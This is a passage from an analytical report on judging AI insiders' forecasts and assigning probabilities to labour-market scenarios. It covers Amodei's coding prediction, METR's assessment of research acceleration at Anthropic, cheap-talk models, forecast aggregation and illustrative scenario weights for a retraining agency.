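The best-known test of an insider's forecast concerns computer code. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it.

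Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all programmers' code, the prediction was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F based on industry surveys. It estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a poor measurement, but these figures are so far below the prediction that this doesn't matter much.

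The prediction was closer to the truth at Anthropic, but still wrong. Seven months after the speech, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but most coverage repeated the first answer.

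Redwood Research expected the 90% figure to be reached 9 to 15 months after the speech. Twelve months after it, the technology blog Daring Fireball revisited the prediction in *Claim Chowder* (2026), expecting it to look foolish, but concluded from impression rather than a count that the figure might already hold for all code, or even be too low.

According to the same post, the figure misleads people who plan for jobs because much of the code that AI writes belongs to programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines a day, as they did before, and AI adds 900, then AI writes 90% of the code.

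So Amodei was right about the direction but too early by a factor of roughly two to three. A planner could correct for this by stretching an insider's dates instead of dismissing them. At the same event, Amodei expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two, three or perhaps four years, with 70% to 80% confidence. If AI took 12 months to reach 90% of code instead of about 4.5, his dates should be stretched by a factor of 2.7, and two to four years becomes five to eleven. But one case is weak evidence for such a correction, which could be badly wrong if progress is speeding up.

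### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

The table below adds predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI developer xAI. Altman made the first two predictions in the essays *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*, and the third in a post on X.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Wrong. Tesla opened a small service in one city in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
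| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | Wrong. In November 2026, none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Partly right. Programmers took up agents quickly, but most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all |
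| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right, at least in mathematics, where AI solved problems that had been open for decades |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 | Hard to grade. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours |
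| Hassabis, January 2025 | Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, would have an AI-designed drug in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | Wrong. In January 2026, Hassabis gave the end of 2026 as the new date |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Open until 2035 |

This list doesn't give a reliable success rate, because people remember bold predictions and forget dull ones. But the misses are all in the same direction, and they are largest where success depended on cars, drug trials and regulators as well as software. Altman's prediction that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 could hardly have turned out false, because he wrote "may".

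Amodei gave a kinder assessment in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the technology had advanced about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That may be a good record for forecasting an entire technology, but a two-year error matters to the agency because it is as long as one of its accounting courses.

### Self-reports of speed

Even insiders with nothing to gain can be wrong about their own work. METR's early-2025 trial, mentioned earlier, shows this most clearly. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had forecast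 a saving of nearly 40%.

This result is now old, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had been in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

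METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. So the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but its data are very weak evidence of how much.

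Surveys give larger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI use between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a polished chart that few people need. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

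Counts of output don't rely on memory, but estimating productivity from them requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could achieve. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

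### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check on insiders' claims is METR's assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

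METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. dprkay re-plotted the data and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models also fitted well, if the trend became 1.63 times as steep as well. That reading is less dramatic because the jump need not happen again.

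METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would account for a rise to about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

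Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted evidence to keep it from helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. The published data alone support anything from a slight acceleration to a nearly threefold one, so anyone who believes the twofold figure is partly trusting METR.

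There are good reasons to give METR some trust. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, which makes it more believable when it agrees with the company. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026).

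### When the company's public figure was too low

The same episode shows a company understating how much AI speeds up its work. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

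Anthropic's own safety policy also used a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses a threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. A company may be slow to announce that it has crossed its own warning line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

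The chief executive's forecasts predicted progress sooner than it came, while the company's formal assessment of the present was somewhat low. A planner who discounts everything an AI company says would make the forecasts more accurate but the assessment less accurate.

### When insiders were closer

Insiders judged the speed-up of AI research better than most outsiders did. Mowshowitz notes that people at the leading companies had been saying openly that research was accelerating, and that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a model report about six weeks before METR's assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, a respected outside forecaster, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project, known for its short timelines, was surprised too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most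 aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. They have since moved their forecasts much earlier.

The comparison makes insiders look slightly more reliable than they are, because METR's estimate depends on Anthropic's data. If the company's scores are wrong, both the insiders and METR are wrong.

Even the staff's own estimates of their speed may have been less inflated than in 2025. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with the company progressing only twice as fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that better methods supply 60 of every 100 units of normal progress and extra compute supplies the other 40. If total progress doubles to 200 units while compute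 grows as before, methods must supply 160 units, or 2.7 times as much. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must grow by the square of 2.7, or about 7 times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about 10 times.

Each step depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But anyone who still divides every insider's figure by a correction from the 2025 trial is probably correcting too much.

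An insider's forecast can also be wrong while its critics are further off in the other direction. Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify that forecast by the middle of the year. It also said AI might by then be making research engineering inside the companies about two times faster. If Cotra's estimate is even half right, AI was already past that level at Anthropic in October 2026.

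### Words that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to send it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

In a small version of their model, an insider knows how many years remain before an AI milestone. A planner knows only that any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and wants to prepare for the true date. The insider wants the planner to prepare for one year before the true date. If the planner believed the insider's exact figures, an insider who knew the answer was 5 would say 4. The planner would learn to add a year, the insider would start saying 3, and soon the planner would learn nothing from the figures.

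A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the insider says only "soon" or "late", and the planner takes "soon" to mean 0 to 7 years and "late" to mean 7 to 10. The planner prepares for the middle of the range, which is 3.5 years or 8.5 years. An insider who knows the answer is exactly 7 wants the planner to prepare for 6. Since 6 is 2.5 years away from both, this insider doesn't care which word to use. Anyone who knows a smaller number prefers "soon" and anyone who knows a larger one prefers "late", so neither has a reason to lie. The dividing line is

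dividing line = 5 + 2 × bias

where the bias is how many years too early the insider wants the planner to prepare. With a bias of one year, the line is at 7. At 2.5 years it reaches 10, so every insider says "soon" and the planner learns nothing.

In this model, a planner who hears "two years" from even a mildly biased insider can conclude only that the milestone will probably come within seven years. Real insiders are somewhat more constrained, since they have reputations to protect, journalists keep their quotations, and some statements carry legal penalties. Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's published model reports more than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because the company has more safeguards against false statements in the reports.

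### Why acts tell more

An act is good evidence for a claim when the person would lose much more by it if the claim were false. A researcher who gives up valuable shares to warn the public probably means what they say. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but they may still be wrong.

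A company's spending is also only partial evidence of what its leaders believe. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of infrastructure commitments would be ruinous if demand for AI collapsed, so they are stronger evidence than a speech. But investors would bear much of the loss, and the commitments could pay off if AI merely became a very profitable product. Patel's interview with Amodei discusses why a company that expects AGI soon doesn't buy even more compute. A company whose revenue arrives a year later than planned could go bankrupt first, so some caution is compatible with a sincere belief in short timelines.

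A company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, so it has reason to be accurate. But lawyers also list every risk they can think of, because a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving a risk out than for including one. The phrase "may imminently meet" in a prospectus is therefore stronger evidence than the same phrase in an interview, but weaker than a plain statement that Anthropic had met the threshold.

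A company takes a risk when it lets in an evaluator that might contradict it. Anthropic took that risk with METR, but it kept the right to redact, and the report appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public. News of rapid progress could attract investors as well as regulators, so the agency shouldn't assume that the disclosure went against Anthropic's interests.

### Two updates from the same starting point

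To quantify the difference, suppose the agency initially gives a short timeline a 20% chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 4. The probabilities below are illustrative.

An AI executive says in a speech that AI will match top experts within five years. The agency thinks the executive would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, since the claim would still help to raise money. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the agency raises its estimate of the chance that the claim is true from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 27% (odds of 1.5 to 4).

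Now suppose that a company lets an outside evaluator examine its internal records and publish a finding that AI is doing much of the company's research. The agency gives such a finding a probability of 0.6 if short timelines are correct, because many companies would refuse the evaluation even then. It gives the finding a probability of 0.15 if short timelines are wrong, because the records would seldom support it. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 4 and the chance that short timelines are correct rises to 50%.

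If the claim is true, the disclosure is less likely than the speech, but it raises the agency's estimate much more because it would rarely appear if the claim were false. Redactions weaken this evidence if they make it easier for a misleading finding to get through. If they raise the probability of such a disclosure when the claim is false from 0.15 to 0.3, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the chance that the claim is true rises only to 33%.

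By the same figures, if the executive gives a speech about the future of AI and does not make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, and the chance that the claim is true falls from 20% to about 6%. An admission that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than another confident forecast.

### Five insiders who agree

After the executive's visit, a board member points out that four other insiders have said the same thing. If the five claims were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chance would rise from 20% to about 65%.

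They are not independent. They may have seen the same models, read the same internal forecasts, eaten lunch with the same colleagues and own shares in the same company. If one is wrong, the others probably are too. When the errors of *n* people all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the number of independent people they are worth is

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 means they always make the same error. For five insiders with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. As a rough rule, the agency can raise 1.5 to the power of 1.2 instead of 5. That gives a ratio of about 1.6 and a chance of 29%, compared with 27% after the first speech alone.

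Adding more insiders of the same kind barely helps, because together they can never count as more than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, independent opinions. Fortune reported that Amodei and Coxon both warned in September 2026 that something terrifying could happen within months. Their agreement is notable because Amodei was running Anthropic and Coxon had just left it, so their motives differed, but both had learned about AI from inside the company.

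A single source with different evidence adds more. The agency would learn more about its accounting courses from the partner at a local accounting firm who decides how many trainees to hire in 2028 than from a sixth AI executive. Two people whose errors correlate at only 0.2 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones (2 ÷ 1.2). METR is partly independent, since it brought its own methods and motives but used Anthropic's data.

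## Putting probabilities on scenarios

Deciding how far to trust insiders helps the agency judge the likelihood of only one of its five scenarios, rapid transformation. To divide the 100 million, its board also needs to estimate how likely the other four are, unless it decides that such estimates are impossible.

### Whether to use numbers at all

The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of its 2030 scenarios as out of scope. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities won't remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Its scenarios would also be hard to assign probabilities to, because it expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another.

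In *Preparing for the Age of AI*, last updated in August 2026, Germany's appliedAI Institute instead gives a plateau a 5% chance over 36 months, progress at the recent pace 50%, and accelerating progress 45%. The institute uses these figures to sort its advice to governments. It recommends a large retraining platform in every scenario, but labels a contingency plan for sudden mass job losses "45%" because only accelerating progress would call for it.

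The appliedAI Institute reached the 5% by judgement. Its analysts found strong progress in four drivers: model design and training, the autonomy of agents, automated research and software engineering, and robotics. They reasoned that a plateau would require all four to reverse at once. That makes a plateau look too unlikely if one cause could stop several drivers together. Suppose, for illustration, that each driver has a 30% chance of stalling. The chance that all four stall is less than 1% (0.3⁴) if they are independent, but 30% if they would all stall for the same reason, such as a shortage of chips.

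The 5% also describes a much narrower event than the agency's stall, so the agency would be wrong to copy it into its own plan. The institute gives 5% to AI improving only marginally for three years. By the agency's test, a doubling time that lengthens from four months to eight can count as a stall, even though the time horizon would still grow about 23-fold in three years at that pace.

### The quarrel over emissions scenarios

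A generation ago, climate researchers argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presented 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*, and two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied there.

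*Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises the dispute over whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. Schneider held that policymakers need probabilities to judge a risk and decide how to respond, and that even a subjective estimate is better coming from experts than from users who know less. Grübler and Nakicenovic answered that emissions depend on social systems, which differ fundamentally from natural ones. They argued that where people are truly ignorant, a subjective probability hides the uncertainty behind spurious expert opinion. Schneider replied that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure. He later said it is useless to tell policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without telling them how likely that is.

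Schneider was right that users would supply their own numbers. The climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon estimated future warming by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely. But equal weights depend on how many scenarios the writers happened to produce. Two of the agency's five scenarios involve a stall, so equal weights would give a stall a 40% chance. If the agency had kept the two versions of "stall and crash" separate, that chance would have been 50% (three of six), without any new evidence about AI.

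Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, found that specialists clearly didn't regard the possible emissions in 2100 as equally likely either, though their answers varied widely. The study divided the possible emissions into six ranges and asked 44 specialists to judge, for each of the 15 pairs of ranges, how much more likely one was than the other.

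The point about social systems matters most when readers of the scenarios can change the outcome. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, contrasts officials who set emissions limits with people such as port managers, who can only adapt to the climate they get. To a port manager, other people's decisions are uncertain events like any others. The retraining agency is in the same position, since its choice of courses won't affect the pace of AI.

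The argument resumed in 2020, after two researchers urged the IPCC to attach best-estimate probabilities to its emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, replied that a single set of probabilities can create false certainty and lead to decisions that can be expensive to correct. A flood defence, for example, may have to last more than 50 years. They prefer actions that work across a wide range of futures. This is a good reason for the agency to try more than one set of probabilities. But protection against every future costs money, and the board can't decide how much to buy without some idea of whether a future has a 1% or a 30% chance.

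### Why a good story seems likelier than it is

Each detail added to a scenario can only lower its probability. Suppose the agency's page for "crash with continued progress" lists ten dated events, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it drops to about 11% if each event has an 80% chance instead.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. When they described a politically active woman called Linda, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the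 Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and gave a higher figure on average. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine, so the forecasters overlooked that the invasion was an extra condition.

Working through scenarios can make this worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards they rated many of the outcomes as more likely than before, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who generally forecast better, were more prone to this because they could find something plausible in each story. Ho and colleagues cite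 a study that found extreme cases of the same error among delegates to the 2015 Paris climate conference.

The agency's board should therefore write down its probabilities before it reads the five narratives, and again afterwards. If the second set adds up to 160%, dividing every figure by 1.6 brings the total back to 100% but doesn't remove the distortion, since the probabilities of the most vivid scenarios have probably risen the most. Paired comparisons are one way to avoid this problem, because nobody has to produce a total. Five scenarios and a category for everything else make 15 pairs.

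### Classes of futures

The remedy is to assign each probability to a broad class of futures and treat the story as one example from that class. *Global-Change Scenarios* calls such a class a "thick slice," meaning all the futures that resemble one scenario more than any other in the set. For example, the story might describe a 40% fall in AI shares in March 2028, while the probability covers a fall of at least 40% at any time before the end of 2031, which is far more likely.

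The classes must exclude one another and together cover everything, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. The agency's three axes can meet this condition if it turns them into questions that somebody could answer on 31 December 2031 (the thresholds are illustrative):

- Since January 2027, has capability spent the most time stalling, continuing at its earlier pace, or accelerating?
- Have AI shares fallen by at least 40% within two years, and has spending on new data centres fallen by at least a quarter? If not, funding has held.
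- Do most local accounting firms let AI finish whole jobs without a person checking each one? If not, adoption has been gradual.

The agency can also use these rules to classify futures that nobody wrote a story about. For example, if progress continues until the end of 2028 and then stalls for three years, that counts as a stall. The agency still needs to reserve some probability for futures that the questions describe badly, such as a war that cuts off the chip supply or a years-long legal ban on large training runs.

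### Combining forecasts that disagree

The agency asks three advisers how likely capability is to take the accelerating path. They answer 5%, 20% and 70%. *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that there is no generally accepted method for combining experts' estimates, and the two most common methods give different results here.

The simple average is (5% + 20% + 70%) ÷ 3, or 32%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, the agency first converts each probability into odds, which gives 0.053, 0.25 and 2.33. It then multiplies the odds and takes the cube root, because there are three. The result is odds of 0.313, which is a probability of 0.313 ÷ 1.313, or 24%.

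Using the average makes sense when the advisers hold rival theories, one of which is probably right, and the agency can't tell which. The agency is then giving each theory a one-third chance. Averages also stay consistent when the agency merges two classes or splits one, which is useful for a set of scenarios.

The geometric mean is apt when the advisers reason in broadly the same way and choose their numbers carefully, but weigh the evidence differently. Its advantage is that it gives the same result whether the agency combines the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all three advisers see a result with a likelihood ratio of 2. Doubling their odds gives probabilities of 10%, 33% and 82%, and the geometric mean of the new odds is 0.626, exactly double the old one. With the simple average, the order changes the result. The agency gets 42% if the advisers update first,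 but 48% if it averages first and then updates.

The geometric mean is also more sensitive to an extreme forecast. If the first adviser had said 0.1% instead of 5%, it would have fallen from 24% to 8%, while the average would only have fallen from 32% to 30%. If any adviser says 0%, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others think.

Both methods always give a figure between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be wrong when each adviser knows something the others don't. Suppose three advisers start at 10%, and each then sees an independent piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, that raises their estimate to 20%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the original odds by 2.25³ and arrive at 56%, but both methods give 20%. Staying close to the average is safer when the advisers are insiders from the same company, who have mostly seen the same evidence.

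### Weighting forecasters by their record

The agency could also give more weight to advisers who have been right before. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 5% chance of being above the high one, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle one.

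Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one correct answer fall below their range, one above it, and nine in each half of it. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with three answers below the range, three above it and seven in each half scores about 0.10. An expert with five below, five above and five in each half scores about 0.0001. To get each expert's weight, Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well by giving very wide ranges. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would get more than 700 times the weight of the second. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

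The method needs ten or more good test questions from the same field, numerical answers, and experts willing to take a test that could make them lose their influence. This is harder for AI because the questions that already have answers cover benchmarks and periods of a year or two, whereas the agency is asking about 2031. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented change. Twenty questions about AI progress also provide less evidence than twenty independent questions would, since anyone who underestimated one benchmark probably underestimated the rest. With only three advisers, the agency should start with equal weights. It can use last year's vacancies and the latest AI test results to check whether any adviser is badly overconfident.

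### How well forecasters have predicted AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier for its extinction forecasts, also included shorter-term questions. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

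The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than participants expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A strong general forecasting record is therefore not enough reason to prefer superforecasters on AI capability. But scores on these three benchmarks rose together, so they are weak evidence for always preferring the experts, and they don't show which group would better predict employment.

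Forecasters have mostly revised their longer-range forecasts toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters could have predicted that the date would keep moving earlier, they should have moved it all at once. But one large surprise could explain much of the change, and some forecasters have expected progress too soon, including those who predicted an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. The agency should be slow to dismiss forecasts of rapid progress, but it has no sound basis for automatically making every forecast date earlier.

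AI systems are now competent forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports results from the institute's own test, but the comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. In a Metaculus tournament between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and professional forecasters still beat them narrowly. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of when superforecasters expected AI to win. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues for combining people with AI.

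The agency could therefore get cheap and fairly good forecasts of next year's vacancies from an AI system. For forecasts of 2031, it has no track record to check for either people or AI systems.

### The agency's weights

All the figures in this part are illustrative. The agency first sets aside 10% for futures that its three questions describe badly. It then works through the questions in order, and each answer depends on the ones before it.

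On capability, the three advisers hold rival theories about whether AI can speed up research faster than research gets harder. The agency therefore takes the simple average of their probabilities for acceleration, 32%, and rounds it to 30%. It gives a stall 25%, far more than the appliedAI Institute's 5%, because the agency defines a stall more broadly, covers a period two years longer, and thinks a crash alone could cause one. That leaves 45% for continued progress.

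To estimate the chance of a funding crash, the agency starts from Greenwood and colleagues' finding that about half of the industries whose shares had doubled crashed within two years. The agency is looking five years ahead, which allows more time for a crash, but its definition also requires spending on data centres to fall. It puts the chance of a crash at 70% if capability stalls, 40% if progress continues, and 20% if it accelerates. It then judges how far employers would adopt AI in each case. Multiplying the probabilities in each row gives the chance of that route.

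| Capability | Funding | Adoption | Chance of this route | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls, 25% | Crashes, 70% | Either | 17.5% | Stall and crash |
| Stalls, 25% | Holds, 30% | Fast, 80% | 6.0% | Stall without a crash |
| Stalls, 25% | Holds, 30% | Gradual, 20% | 1.5% | Remainder |
| Continues, 45% | Crashes, 40% | Either | 18.0% | Crash with continued progress |
| Continues, 45% | Holds, 60% | Gradual, 70% | 18.9% | Continued progress with gradual adoption |
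| Continues, 45% | Holds, 60% | Fast, 30% | 8.1% | Rapid transformation |
| Accelerates, 30% | Crashes, 20% | Fast, 80% | 4.8% | Rapid transformation |
| Accelerates, 30% | Crashes, 20% | Gradual, 20% | 1.2% | Remainder |
| Accelerates, 30% | Holds, 80% | Gradual, 40% | 9.6% | Continued progress with gradual adoption |
| Accelerates, 30% | Holds, 80% | Fast, 60% | 14.4% | Rapid transformation |

The agency now puts the two combinations it struck out earlier into the remainder, because they are unlikely but not impossible. It adds up the probabilities of the routes to each scenario, multiplies each total by 0.9 to make room for the 10% it set aside, and rounds the five results to the nearest 5%. It then assigns whatever is left to the remainder.

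| Scenario | Sum of routes | After setting aside 10% | Weight | Chance that accounting vacancies halve by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall and crash | 17.5% | 15.8% | 15% | 25% |
| Stall without a crash | 6.0% | 5.4% | 5% | 50% |
| Crash with continued progress | 18.0% | 16.2% | 15% | 55% |
| Continued progress with gradual adoption | 28.5% | 25.7% | 25% | 25% |
| Rapid transformation | 27.3% | 24.6% | 25% | 90% |
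| Remainder | 2.7% | 12.4% | 15% | 40% |

The agency's 25% for rapid transformation is higher than the 14% that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave to rapid progress by 2030. The agency's figure covers an extra year and doesn't require AI to master physical work. It also includes futures in which AI merely keeps improving but employers adopt it quickly.

The agency can change the inputs to see which ones matter. If it had used the geometric mean, 24%, and moved the difference to continued progress, the probability of rapid transformation would have fallen from 25% to 22%. Relying only on the first adviser would have given 14%, and relying only on the third would have given 41%. If acceleration with steady funding led to fast adoption 40% of the time instead of 60%, the probability would drop to 20%. So the guess about employers matters more than the choice between the two averages,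 and the agency can improve that guess by talking to employers.

The last column of the table uses conditional probabilities, which van Vuuren and colleagues proposed as a compromise in the climate dispute. They ran an energy model 750 times with ranges of inputs suited to each storyline. This let them estimate the spread of emissions within each storyline without judging how likely the storylines were. The agency also has a weight for each scenario, so it can multiply each weight by the chance in the last column and add the results, which gives a 49% chance that accounting vacancies will halve.

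The board can compare this with direct forecasts. One of the agency's advisers had put the chance of halved vacancies at 15%, but rapid transformation alone contributes 22.5% (25% × 90%), so the adviser can't accept both the 25% and the 90%. The agency can ask whether the adviser thinks transformation is less likely than it does or expects many bookkeeping jobs to survive it.

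## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

The agency has five scenarios and a weight for each, but its board still has to divide the 100 million. To do that, the board estimates what each possible budget would achieve in each scenario, then picks a rule for comparing the results.

### Three budgets in five scenarios

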